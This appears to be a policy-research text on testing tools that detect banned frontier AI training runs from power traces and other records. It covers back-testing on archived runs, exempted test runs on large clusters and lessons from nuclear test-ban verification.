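Some assumptions can fail a back-test without any power trace. The facility-meter method of Kimpson and colleagues searches for cycles no longer than about 3.3 seconds. Llama 3's largest version has 405 billion weights, and Meta raised its batch size from 4 million tokens to 8 million, and then to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, one step with the largest batch takes

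6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^7) ≈ 3.9 × 10^19 operations.

At 40% of their peak rate, 16,384 H100s perform about 6.6 × 10^18 operations a second, so each step would last about six seconds with the largest batch and about 1.5 and three seconds with the two smaller ones. The run's main cadence would therefore have left the search band when Meta doubled the batch size for the second time.

Solar Open's training steps probably took even longer. Each GPU processed 28 sequences of about 4,096 tokens per step. Lablup reports speeds of 5,500 tokens a second on 16 servers and 4,267 on 60 servers before tuning. Given the model's size, these must be speeds per GPU. A step would then take 21 to 27 seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives a range of one to ten seconds, which includes the Llama 3 estimate but not this one.

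These estimates give developers a reason to widen the search band. The tracker might still have detected either run without that change, because sharp drops in power also produce weaker, faster rhythms, and a long step may contain shorter cycles.

Public traces can also test how tools handle inference. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that busy inference has no regular cycle. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, serving a fixed number of requests at once produced a regular cycle, because the requests started together, finished at about the same time and were replaced together. Real users' requests are less synchronized, but a bulk evaluation job may follow this pattern. The dataset also includes random arrivals and replayed user traffic, so testers can compare false-alarm rates under all three conditions.

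The power traces of Vercellino and colleagues also support the assumption that the servers' power rises and falls together. When they fine-tuned a model with 70 billion weights on 2 to 16 servers, the typical variation in total power grew in proportion to the number of servers. Independent fluctuations would have grown only as the square root. However, their measure covers the whole session, including loading and other pauses that all the servers share. Anyone could use the released data to check whether the fast rhythm alone grows in the same way.

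### Running a back-test

**Validation requires knowing what actually ran.** A scheduler's log shows that a job held certain chips, but the chips may have spent that time loading data or waiting. Lablup divided its record into phases by counting heavy writing to storage as saving, heavy reading with mostly idle GPUs as loading, and everything else as training. This kind of rule is useful for studying storage but too loose for scoring a detector, because it labels any unexplained interval as training.

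The labels should also come from evidence the tool doesn't use. If GPU activity determines both the label and the tool's result, the test is circular. Storage traffic is a good independent check on a power-based tool. About every 2 hours and 13 minutes, each of Solar Open's 60 servers wrote about 20 gigabytes, or 1.2 terabytes in all. That is about 12 bytes for each of the model's 102 billion weights, enough to store the weights and the optimiser's two running averages at four bytes per number.

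If the operator kept the saved states, the verifier could load one, repeat the training up to the next, and compare the result with that next saved state, allowing for rounding differences. For Solar Open, this would take about 1,070 GPU-hours and well under 10^22 operations.

The developers hand over the finished tool before an independent custodian opens the test records, as in a blind trial. Public datasets are suitable for development, but the final test needs unpublished records because developers may already have tuned their tools to the public ones.

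Tools should be scored blind. The custodian cuts the records into pieces of equal length, removes names and dates, and mixes training with permitted work. Both kinds of work have to come from the same chips and sensors. The labelled MIT jobs are all training, and Acme contains no user-facing services. If a tester combined the MIT jobs, which ran on V100s, with inference recorded on H100s, a tool could score perfectly by telling the chips apart. All the pieces of a job also have to stay on the same side of any split between tuning and test data. This matters for the MIT challenge datasets because many of their roughly 18,000 GPU traces come from the same jobs.

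The report should break down misses by hardware and training method, because an overall detection rate may hide that a tool missed every example of reinforcement learning, or that the records contained none. For each combination of hardware and method, it should give the number of separate runs as well as the number of windows. Solar Open's 55 days contain 15,840 five-minute windows but only one model on one cluster. Even five separate runs without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45%.

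### What a good score leaves open

Records of past training runs may lack the signal a verification tool needs because the installed sensor couldn't capture it. Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues found in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* that a server's built-in power readings were too coarse to use. They attached external meters that took 200 readings a second and identified known programs on one server with scores of up to 98%. Testers can't add a better meter to a run that has already finished. A 30-second window of Acme's telemetry contains two readings, but Rahman and Tajdari's classifier expects 30, so a failure on Acme's data would be weak evidence against the classifier.

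Traffic records suffer less from slow sampling, because a network counter keeps adding up bytes between readings. Lablup recorded these counters during the Solar Open run, which trained six copies of the model on 80 GPUs each. To average about 204 gigabytes of gradients, each copy had to send about 340 gigabytes per step. With 27-second steps, that is at least 150 megabytes a second per GPU, which is 300 times the limit implied by Sarbakysh and Moskvin's small experiment. Checking this prediction against the counters would test a traffic limit at 120 times the scale of that experiment.

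Operators of past runs also had no reason to hide them from a verifier, so a tool that detects all of these runs may still miss concealed training. If it misses openly run training on suitable records, developers have good grounds to reject or repair it. Because power adds up at a shared meter, testers can add a recorded inference load to a recorded training load to find out how much inference would mask the training. They cannot use old recordings to show how the chips would have behaved under a different schedule.

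Records of past training runs become outdated quickly, even when the chips stay the same. In the Acme profiles, a newer version of the training software left the GPUs idle less often and ran about 16% faster with the same model on the same type of chip. Tools that look for idle periods would have a weaker signal to detect with the newer software. Public records also cover mostly conventional pretraining and fine-tuning, with very little on reinforcement learning or training across distant sites.

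### Selection, editing and trade secrets

An owner who chooses which records to hand over can skew the result. Suppose a company has completed 40 large runs and a tool would miss ten of them. If the company supplies 20 of the other 30, the tool appears to detect everything, though its true detection rate is 75%. A state that plans to cheat would welcome this result. A company that opposes the halt could instead supply the runs that the tool is most likely to miss. The verifier should therefore obtain a complete list of runs first and choose from it at random.

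The utility's slow readings can help check the owner's list of training runs. A month-long run at 90 megawatts uses about 65 million kilowatt-hours, so an owner can't easily omit it without leaving a gap between the declared work and the electricity bill. The verifier can also add up a detailed power trace over each 15-minute interval and compare it with the utility's figure. This would expose missing hours or invented runs, but not an edit that smoothed out power fluctuations within an interval while preserving the average.

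A cryptographic commitment lets a verifier detect later edits to a training run's records. At the end of each hour, the recording system computes a short fingerprint of that hour's file and sends it to a log outside the owner's control. Changing even one reading changes the fingerprint, so an edited file no longer matches the one in the log. Because each hour has its own fingerprint, the owner can reveal a randomly chosen hour and keep the rest private.

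A commitment does not prove that the original reading was true or that nobody altered the record before the owner made the commitment. For older records, the verifier has to rely on agreement among sources that would be hard to falsify together, such as utility readings, network counters, saved model states and repair invoices.

Owners also have legitimate reasons to withhold traces, since a competitor with the full record could learn a good deal about how they train their models. Tang and colleagues used 60-second samples of seven GPU readings to identify, with up to 93% accuracy, which of 26 model designs was running. Storage traffic can reveal the number of weights, as the Solar Open figures show. In the same run, the time between saves rose from 2.2 to 3.3 hours when the developers moved to longer texts, then fell to 1.4 hours at the next stage.

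The verifier can instead run the tool at the owner's facility, on a computer with no outside connection that both sides have inspected and installed. The verifier loads the frozen tool and checks the records against their commitments. Only an agreed tally leaves the building, such as the number of runs the tool missed on each type of chip. Verdicts for individual time windows would reveal more, because their timing could show when a run started or stopped.

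This arrangement makes errors harder to investigate, since the developers learn that the tool missed a run but not why. To help with this, the parties could agree to share a few extra summaries, such as the usual cycle length in the missed runs. The arrangement also lets the owner study the tool. That does limited harm, because a sound test already assumes that a cheating state knows the design, but the verifier should still prevent the owner from keeping a working copy to practice against.

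### Preserving and recording before a halt

States could require operators to preserve records from the start of negotiations. These would have to include power readings, job logs, software settings, network counters, meter calibrations and wiring plans. Without the wiring plan, for instance, nobody can tell which chips a meter covered. Operators would need explicit instructions to save temporary records, such as those in Meta's ring buffer, because they disappear in normal operation.

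Storage is not a serious obstacle. Lablup's 55 days of telemetry took up about 126 gigabytes, while the cluster's stored files, mostly saved model states, grew by about 510 terabytes over the same period. A building meter that takes ten four-byte readings a second produces about 0.3 gigabytes in three months.

Preserving records cannot improve poor measurements, so installing the treaty's own sensors while large runs are still legal would be far more valuable. Inspectors could place fast meters near the chips and at the building's power supply, and record training and inference with the same equipment. These recordings would provide the measurements of large-scale training needed to calibrate a simulator, and would also serve as a reference archive, like the one nuclear monitors keep of signals from past tests.

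Operators could also try agreed disguises during these runs, such as power smoothing or a less regular schedule. In a three-month run, 59 one-hour trials would take less than 3% of the time. Inspectors would need to spread the trials over different sites, chips and training methods. They would also need to limit each trial or work on a copy of the model, because some disguises make training less effective.

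Developers have little commercial reason to volunteer to record their training runs, and a fixed recording period before a halt might encourage them to rush through as much training as possible. States could reduce that incentive by starting the recordings now, at publicly funded clusters and under confidential agreements with companies, without waiting for a treaty date. The archive would be most useful in the first years of a halt, before operators install a new generation of chips, because it would contain no large training runs on those chips.

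## Exempted test runs on large clusters

To find out what large-scale training looks like on chips installed during a halt, somebody would have to train on a large cluster. That need not mean a large training run, because the size of a run depends on more than the size of the cluster:

size of a run = number of chips × operations per second on each chip × seconds

Stopping a test run early limits what it can produce. The power swings and network traffic that a verification tool is designed to detect depend mainly on the number of chips and appear within the first few training steps. A test that uses every chip at a site for five minutes can therefore match the physical scale of a banned run while doing only a tiny fraction of its computation.

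### How much computation a test uses

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (about 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak), would perform 1.2 × 10^22 operations in five minutes, 3.5 × 10^24 in a day and about 3 × 10^26 in 90 days. Only the 90-day run would exceed a limit of 10^26 operations. Fifty-nine five-minute tests, enough to show a 95% detection rate if the tool misses none, would use about 7 × 10^23 operations, or 0.7% of that limit. They would occupy the cluster for just under five hours, not counting preparation.

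A five-minute test run contains 300 training steps at one step a second, or 50 at the six seconds a step estimated for Llama 3's largest batches. Five minutes is also the length of one window in the facility-meter method. The method's sequential test needs at least two windows to raise an alarm, so checking it takes at least ten minutes of training.

Each test should start from fresh random weights, so that no learning carries over between tests. By the 6 × N × D rule, a five-minute test could train a model with 405 billion weights on about 5 billion tokens, using about 10^22 operations. Meta used trillions of tokens for its Llama 3 model of that size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider models trained with about 10^22 operations to have been harmless so far, in MIRI's draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

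The risk grows if an operator saves the weights and continues from them in the next test. Fifty-nine tests in a row would then train one model with nearly a quarter of the 3 × 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues report for DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. One uninterrupted day of training would exceed DeepSeek-V3's total.

### Whether the tests would need an exemption

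*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. The proposals that ban runs above a total number of operations set the limit at 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27. The MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring above 10^22. It also bans more than 10^23 operations of further training on any model that existed before the agreement.

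| Limit on total operations | Time for 100,000 chips to reach it | Five-minute tests that fit, if counted together |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (MIRI draft, monitoring starts) | 4 minutes | 0 |
| 10^23 (MIRI draft, further training of older models) | 42 minutes | 8 |
| 10^24 (MIRI draft, all training) | 7 hours | 83 |
| 10^25 | 2.9 days | 833 |
| 10^27 | 9.5 months | About 83,000 |

A single five-minute test breaks none of these bans, so it needs no exemption from them. But it exceeds the MIRI draft's monitoring limit of 10^22 operations by a fifth. The state would therefore have to give the treaty's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the operations in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A four-minute test would stay below the limit and avoid these requirements, but testers should not use it for that purpose,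 because an unannounced run on 100,000 chips is what other states would fear.

A treaty could also count a series of tests as one run. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which developers train many versions of a model to compare settings. Under a strict reading, all 59 tests might therefore count as one run. Their total would still be below 10^24, but 84 tests would exceed it. If every test continued training the same older model, the ninth would push the total past the 10^23 limit.

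Other rules in the draft would obstruct testing more than the limits on operations. The technical body may restrict the bandwidth between chips to prevent training, and testers would have to lift any such restriction first. Runs above 10^22 operations may use only approved techniques. The draft also restricts research on training methods that evade its limits or make training possible outside monitored facilities. A red team's disguised runs might break these rules even though ordinary training could satisfy them. The tests most informative about a determined cheat are therefore the most likely to need special permission.

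Koopmanschap and Barten also list caps on computing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second. If such a cap applied to training, even a one-minute test on the example cluster could need an exemption. The cluster would exceed the lower cap from the first second, and only 25,000 of its chips could train together under that cap. Whether the cluster exceeded the higher cap would depend on the counting rule, because its peak speed is just under 10^20 operations a second.

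*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", infrastructure that would prevent training runs above a threshold. If states enforced a limit with such technology, testers who needed to exceed it would need both an exemption and a way to lift the block on their cluster temporarily. The treaty would have to protect that release against misuse.

### Four designs

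In a **short burst of real training**, the chips run ordinary training code on ordinary text for a few minutes, starting from random weights. The step pattern, gradient exchange and weight update are real, as is the signal's path through the site's electrical equipment. The model's intermediate results are less realistic, because untrained weights produce different values from trained ones. In a mixture-of-experts model, untrained weights may also divide the work differently among the experts. Testers can copy the batch size and text length of a later training stage, but they cannot reproduce its weights without doing the training.

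**Retraining a public model.** An operator repeats the training of a model whose weights are already public, so a faithful repetition adds no new capability. The example cluster could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about 21 hours, long enough to include failures, restarts and saved states. However, public models may not represent the newest designs, and their developers may not have released the training data. Spreading a run over many more chips than it was designed for also changes its timing.

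This design carries the greatest risk, because better data or algorithms could produce a much more capable model from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. With methods three years newer, a run of 3 × 10^24 operations could match an original run of about 8 × 10^25. Inspectors would therefore have to ensure that the operator uses the original code and data. Continuing to train the public weights would be riskier still, because it could improve an already capable model. The draft's 10^23 limit is meant to prevent such large modifications.

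Stand-in runs use ordinary training code to process random tokens, from which a model can learn little except how often each token occurs. Timing, memory use and network traffic should stay close to those of real training because they depend mostly on the sizes of the model and the batch. Power draw may differ because it also depends on the numbers the chips multiply. Both sides can contribute to the random seed that generates the tokens, and inspectors can regenerate the tokens later to confirm that nobody substituted real text.

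A simpler stand-in alternates matrix multiplication with data exchange and has no model, so there is nothing to destroy afterward and the run is easier to permit. But the testers have to build each feature of the signal themselves, so they may leave out a feature that a tool needs, or exaggerate one.

A test run can discard its weight updates. The chips load a trained public model, process real text, exchange gradients and calculate new weights, but every step starts from the original weights, so the model is no more capable at the end than at the start. This design can use realistic numbers throughout. On a single GPU, Kimpson's signature check flagged such runs as reliably as ordinary training.

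The weights stay the same, so the signal does not change over time, as it might in a real run. The code also has to write the new weights to memory before discarding them, because skipping this step would alter the update phase, which single-chip classifiers rely on. Writing them to a spare copy would take about two bytes per weight on top of the usual 16.

An operator who secretly kept the gradients would gain little, because all of them would be computed from the same starting weights. A day's worth of gradients would amount to one very precise training step instead of tens of thousands of successive ones. The greater danger is that someone removes the instruction to discard the updates, which would turn the test into real training of an already capable model.

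| Design | What is faithful | What is not | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short bursts | Step pattern, traffic, weight updates | Later-stage numbers, long-run behaviour | A barely trained model |
| Retraining a public model | Nearly everything, including restarts | The newest models and methods | A public model's equivalent, or a better model if someone cheats |
| Meaningless data | Timing, traffic, weight updates | Power, until testers match it to real training | A useless model |
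| Discarded updates | Timing, traffic, numbers from a trained model | Changes in the weights over time | The same public model |

The designs work best together. Testers could run a short burst and a discarded-update run on the same large cluster and compare the signals. If the signals matched, states would have good reason to use discarded updates for longer tests, which would otherwise produce a powerful model.

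Discarded updates also create a legal problem. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", which arguably excludes a run that leaves them unchanged. An operator caught training could then claim to have discarded the updates, and power readings could not disprove it. A treaty should count runs that discard their updates as training unless the operator announced them in advance.

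### Matching a stand-in to real training

A chip uses more energy when more of its bits switch between 0 and 1, so two runs that perform the same operations on different values can draw different amounts of power. In the A100 experiments of Kimpson and colleagues, energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format, 1.88 with the values, and 1.04 with where the chip stored the data. A stand-in therefore has to use the same number format as the training it represents and, second in importance, similar values.

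Energy use was lowest for matrices of zeros, higher for matrices with only four distinct values, and higher still for those with half their columns set to zero. Ordinary random numbers took about as much energy as values chosen to imitate a real model, which is encouraging for tests that use random numbers in place of real ones. But training on random text does not guarantee random numbers inside the model. As the model adjusts to meaningless data, its intermediate results may settle into a narrower range than in real training.

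The wrong values could spoil a test. Suppose a chip draws 400 watts while computing and 280 while exchanging gradients. A stand-in whose values cut the power drawn while computing by 30% would draw 280 watts in both phases, so the rhythm in power draw would disappear and the tool would seem to fail. Values that use too much energy would exaggerate the rhythm and make the tool look better than it is. The values can also affect timing. In one of the A100 experiments, the chip ran about 5% faster on the values that used the least energy than on those that used the most.

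Testers can check how closely the stand-in matches real training by alternating the two on the same chips in a small system. They would compare the power in each phase, the depth and length of each power drop, the variation between steps and the network traffic. They should use an external probe, because an A100's own power readings update about every tenth of a second and cover only a quarter of that time. Agreement within 2–3% is a reasonable target, since the energy measurements of Kimpson and colleagues differed by about that much between A100s.

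The comparison should cover several stages of a real run, because the model's numbers change as it learns. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s can train for about a week before reaching 10^22 operations, so this work would need no approval under the MIRI draft. Testers should also train a classifier to distinguish the stand-in from real training. If the classifier succeeds on new recordings, they must check whether the verification tool relies on the same difference.

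A match on 16 chips does not guarantee one on 100,000. Testers would repeat the comparison at each larger size where they can run real training, ending with a short run on the full cluster. They would also need to repeat it for each type of chip, number format and major change in the training software, and for each disguise that alters the model's numbers.

### What short tests miss

A five-minute test may include a hardware failure but will rarely include the recovery. At one failure every half-hour, about nine of the 59 tests would be interrupted, but reloading the model could take half an hour. Large runs may save their state only every few hours, so most five-minute tests would not include a save either.

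Testers can add some of these events without using much more computation. They could record a few minutes of training, disable a chip, let the software reload the model, and then record a few more minutes. The test would last most of an hour but use only about twice as many operations as a single burst, because the chips barely compute during the reload.

Slow changes are harder to include in a short test. The cadence may drift over hours, and cooling and user demand vary with the time of day. Recordings can also differ between days for no obvious reason. Kimpson's check, for example, flagged 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the next. Running a five-minute test every hour for a day would take 2.9 × 10^23 operations in total. These tests would sample the changing conditions but would not show how a continuous run drifts.

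Testers can use a smaller cluster for the longer periods. A five-minute test on 100,000 chips uses as many operations as training on about 350 chips for a day, and 59 such tests use as many as training on about 680 chips for a month. Testers could therefore combine brief tests on the whole site with long runs on a small part of it. They would still miss any problem that appears only when a very large cluster trains for a long time.

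A few day-long tests could look for such problems, but they could not establish a high detection rate. Fifty-nine days of real training on the example cluster would use 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the 10^26 limit. Discarding the updates would avoid producing a new frontier model, but the tests would still keep the cluster from permitted work for two months. Running only a few long tests is more realistic, mainly to find faults that shorter tests missed.

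### Safeguards

Inspectors from rival states should watch the preparation as well as the test. The MIRI draft gives American and Chinese inspectors a veto over each monitored run. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work beside data-centre staff, question them and examine the hardware. Supervised tests under nuclear agreements are precedents for this kind of access.

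An agreed yearly limit on the total computation used in all exempted tests would prevent a state from dividing a large run into many small ones. Inspectors can enforce part of this limit without trusting the operator's software, because counting the chips and timing a test gives an upper bound on its computation. For example, 100,000 H100s can perform at most 3 × 10^22 operations in five minutes at their 16-bit peak. A cluster that can use faster number formats needs a higher bound or a shorter test.

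Koopmanschap and Barten note that when all the chips are in controlled facilities, the operator can cut a facility's power from a single point. Inspectors could require the operator to do this when the test's time runs out, so that the run ends even if the training program fails to stop.

**Sealed code and data.** The parties would agree on the code, data and settings, record a cryptographic fingerprint of each, and install them from a sealed copy. For tests that start from random weights, both sides would contribute to the random seed, so neither could secretly load a partly trained model. After the test, inspectors could rerun a few randomly chosen steps to check that the agreed program ran.

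**Destroying the weights.** Bulk storage should stay disconnected during a short burst, so that the new weights exist only in memory that loses its contents without power. Limiting outgoing traffic adds protection by slowing any transfer of the weights. A model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, which would take 1.8 hours to send over a connection of 1 gigabit per second.

For monitored runs, the MIRI draft requires the state to give the technical body saved versions of the model on request, including the finished one. That makes sense when inspectors want to study what the model can do. In a verification test it would create unnecessary copies, so the rules for tests should instead require that the saved versions be destroyed.

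The parties should publish the number of tests, the operations used and the detection rate for each broad type of run, including tests the tool failed. Otherwise a state could announce only its successes. The parties should withhold the details of any disguise that worked and the tool's results for individual windows, because these could help someone cheat later.

### Objections and replies

An exemption could be used as a cover for real training. An operator might use the test time to improve a secret model or, if caught training elsewhere, claim to have been running a test. A fixed schedule of sites and times would rule out that excuse, because any run outside it would be a violation. Random starting weights, sealed code and power cuts make it much harder to improve a secret model during a test.

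Even with these measures, engineers would gain experience of training on 100,000 chips, which could help a state that later abandons the halt. Using published code and withholding performance logs from the operator would reduce this benefit. Stand-in runs on meaningless data would reduce it further, because engineers would learn nothing from them about which data or settings make a better model. But the engineers would still get practice keeping a very large cluster running.

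A host could also learn from the tests which disguised runs the tool misses, and repeat those disguises later. The tool's team should therefore score the recordings elsewhere and give the host only a combined result. A host with its own copy of the tool could still record its power supply during the test and score the recording itself. Without the test, it would have no legal recordings of disguised training at full scale.

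The parties could limit this advantage by testing most disguises on small clusters and using full-scale tests mainly for ordinary training. When they need to test a disguise at full scale, a jointly run site would be safer than one owned by a party that might cheat. Sharing the recordings equally would prevent any one state from gaining an advantage, though it would also spread knowledge of any weakness.

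Some states may object that any exemption weakens the ban. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies with a financial stake to put substantial effort into meeting any condition for relaxing an agreement, regardless of the condition's purpose. Companies could likewise present commercial training as verification research to qualify for a test exemption. To prevent this, the treaty could let only its technical body propose tests, allow only agreed test designs, and end the exemption on a fixed date unless the parties renew it.

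Without large-scale tests, states might have to keep useful data centres closed for longer or reopen them on weaker evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when monitoring leaves doubt, and the MIRI draft requires operators to switch chips off if verification cannot provide enough assurance. Short bursts seem well worth the risk because each produces only a barely trained model. The case for a full day of real training is much weaker, because a run with discarded updates could supply most of the same evidence.

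Testing would also help states relax a halt safely. Finke envisages raising the limit on training in steps. Before each increase, the parties would need evidence that their tools can distinguish the larger runs they are about to permit from runs that would remain illegal. Each increase would then allow longer tests without an exemption.

### What published proposals leave open

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in the eight proposals into 34 categories, from on-site inspectors to satellite surveillance. None is a programme for testing verification tools. Four of the proposals require an authority to approve training in advance, so testers could apply to that authority. But approving individual runs would not settle how many tests a state may conduct or who may see the results.

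The MIRI draft comes closer to a test exemption. It allows the technical body to authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. Some of these activities may use more than 10^24 operations under supervision, though the United States and China can each veto them. Verification tests are not on the list, but the director could approve them as another safe activity.

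A separate article puts the technical body in charge of developing better verification methods and leaves the details of how the parties support this work to an annex. That annex could set the yearly budget, the permitted designs and the rule for counting several short tests together. It could also let a red team use disguises that the draft's research restrictions might otherwise forbid. States would probably find these rules easier to negotiate before a halt begins, when none of them has to explain a disputed alarm.

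## How nuclear agreements tested their detectors

The United States and the Soviet Union had to test a detector for an act that their own treaty restricted. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Smaller tests stayed legal, as small training runs might under a halt to frontier-scale training, so a verifier had to measure each explosion's yield as well as detect it. Both countries observed the limit from 1976 but did not ratify the treaty until 1990, partly because they disagreed about how to measure yields.

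### Fourteen years with a poorly calibrated detector

American analysts estimated the yield of Soviet tests from seismic waves, using a formula of the form

M = A + B × log q + correction

M is the magnitude of the waves and q is the yield in kilotons. Analysts fitted A and B to past explosions of known yield, and the correction allows for differences in the rock beneath each test site. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. In most other places the same explosion produces stronger waves, so it looks larger. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 was estimated at 300 kilotons.

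When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. A year later, its scientific panel agreed that the formula needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. This made missed violations less likely but false accusations more likely. Between 1981 and 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appear to exceed the limit, but all of them fall within the scatter analysts would expect from legal tests.

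A few Soviet explosions of known yield would have removed most of this systematic error. The treaty required each side to hand over data on two tests for every geologically distinct testing area, but only after ratification. Some senators opposed ratification because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields, so the data that might have reassured them did not arrive until June 1988. A halt could avoid this problem by making the exchange of calibration records a condition of signing.

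The treaty's limit also took effect almost two years after signature. Both sides could test larger weapons until then, and American tests reached two to seven times the future limit. Developers who knew the starting date of a halt would have a similar reason to hurry.

Politicians also misread the error figures. American officials described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and the same chance of measuring more than 600, so a cheating country could not rely on the error to hide a violation.

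Combining independent methods reduces the error further. If each of Z methods is accurate to within a factor of K, together they are accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√Z), so three methods with a factor of two have a combined factor of about 1.5. Both arguments depend on the errors being random, so they offer much less protection against an operator who can rehearse a disguise.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

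In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measure one nuclear explosion at each country's test site. Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* dates the detailed agreement to 30 May 1988. The Nevada explosion followed on 17 August and the one near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September, with both countries' teams and instruments at each site. The Nevada test cost $25 million, and its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitors, its manager told the Los Angeles Times for *Nevada A-Blast Set*.

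Before the test began, the United States, one of its organisers, already wanted both sides to adopt a method called CORRTEX. It uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. In an official statement, the US government called CORRTEX the most accurate technique available and said it hoped the experiment would help the Soviet Union accept it (Reagan Library, 1988).

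The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX, the instrument American officials preferred, put the Nevada explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit of 150. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, the method American officials had dismissed, gave 140 kilotons, the planned yield. American officials insisted that the test was legal, and it probably was. CORRTEX had a claimed error of 30%, so an explosion below the limit could easily have produced those readings.

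The 30% figure came from four experiments in Nevada and applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. Van der Vink and Paine add that a one-metre error in the distance to the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit.

Results also depended on which part of the signal the analyst used. For a 62-kiloton explosion in granite, one stretch of data gave estimates between 45 and 175 kilotons, averaging 110. A narrower stretch gave estimates between 45 and 75, averaging 60. Analysts knew from earlier tests in similar conditions where to place the narrower stretch. A blind trial would stop developers from making such a choice after seeing the data.

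Two explosions are far too few to measure an error rate, but they could calibrate the instruments because hundreds of earlier tests had established how yield relates to the signal. They also showed that each country could admit the other's specialists to one of its most secret sites. The final protocol provided for both CORRTEX-type and seismic measurements of tests planned above 50 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with leading to ratification on 11 December 1990.

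Van der Vink and Paine, by contrast, consider the argument over yields largely spurious and a way of delaying a complete test ban. Paine had a stake in the dispute too, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had installed its own seismometers in the Soviet Union. But their objection that CORRTEX is useless against secret explosions, because it needs a hole beside an announced one, is hard to answer. Likewise, testing a tool on an exempted training run at a known site and time would show how well it measures declared training, but not whether it finds hidden training.

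Participants valued the contact between the teams as much as the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, is quoted in Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment* as saying that the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. The contact also had risks. The UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) records tension among the site's workers and the presence of intelligence agents in both delegations.

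### A chemical explosion as a stand-in

A moratorium had stopped American nuclear tests by 1993, so the US Department of Energy used chemical explosives instead. In the Non-Proliferation Experiment of 22 September 1993, engineers detonated 1,290 tonnes of blasting agent 389 metres below Rainier Mesa in Nevada. *Comparison of chemical and nuclear explosions* puts the energy at about 1.1 kilotons.

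The chemical explosion produced about the same seismic signal as a nuclear explosion with roughly twice the energy, so treating the two as equal would have led to a badly calibrated detector. *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory seismic yield determination for the NPE* used records of earlier nuclear tests nearby to calculate a yield equivalent to a 1.9-kiloton nuclear explosion, with a standard deviation of 19%. *Regional seismic observations of the Non-Proliferation Experiment at the Livermore NTS Network* estimated 2.2 and 2.3 kilotons from two types of wave.

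Testers who use stand-in runs instead of real AI training need a conversion of this kind, particularly for power draw. The American researchers could work theirs out after nuclear testing had stopped because they had recordings of real nuclear explosions from the same place. Testers would have no such recordings for a new generation of chips, but a few minutes of real training on those chips could provide the comparison.

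The close resemblance also created a problem for verifiers. Ringdal (1989) wrote that no seismic method could reliably distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one of similar yield. A large mine blast could therefore cause a false alarm. Training runs that discard their updates pose the same problem for power sensors.

### Calibrating the worldwide network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but most of its monitoring network already operates. The network uses seismometers, underwater microphones, sensors for very low-pitched sound, and detectors for radioactive particles and gases. Because the treaty permits no nuclear tests to practise on, the network's operators test it with other signals and old recordings.

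Earthquakes are the most plentiful source of test signals. They happen every day, so operators can constantly check that stations work, that clocks agree and that analysts in different places locate the same event. Mine blasts help because mining companies can report exactly when and where they set off the charge. From the 1960s to the late 1980s, the Soviet Union set off 122 nuclear explosions for industrial purposes, far from the usual test sites. Their known locations now help seismologists work out how fast seismic waves travel through different parts of the Earth.

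Archived records of weapons tests are the closest equivalent to logs of past training runs. The Borovoye station in Kazakhstan kept digital recordings of more than 430 underground explosions by the Soviet Union, China, France and Britain, as well as many American ones. Adushkin and An report that the station could detect tests in Nevada down to 2–5 kilotons. When other stations helped identify the rock, it could estimate yields to within about 20%. They describe Borovoye as an extraordinary "sweet spot", so most single stations would presumably do worse.

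Even a rich archive can have unreliable labels. Researchers who classified old recordings of small events near Semipalatinsk often relied on clues such as the time of day. A verifier can't safely rely on such clues, because a cheater can choose when to test. Detectors trained on old AI workloads have a similar problem if their labels come from job names or schedules.

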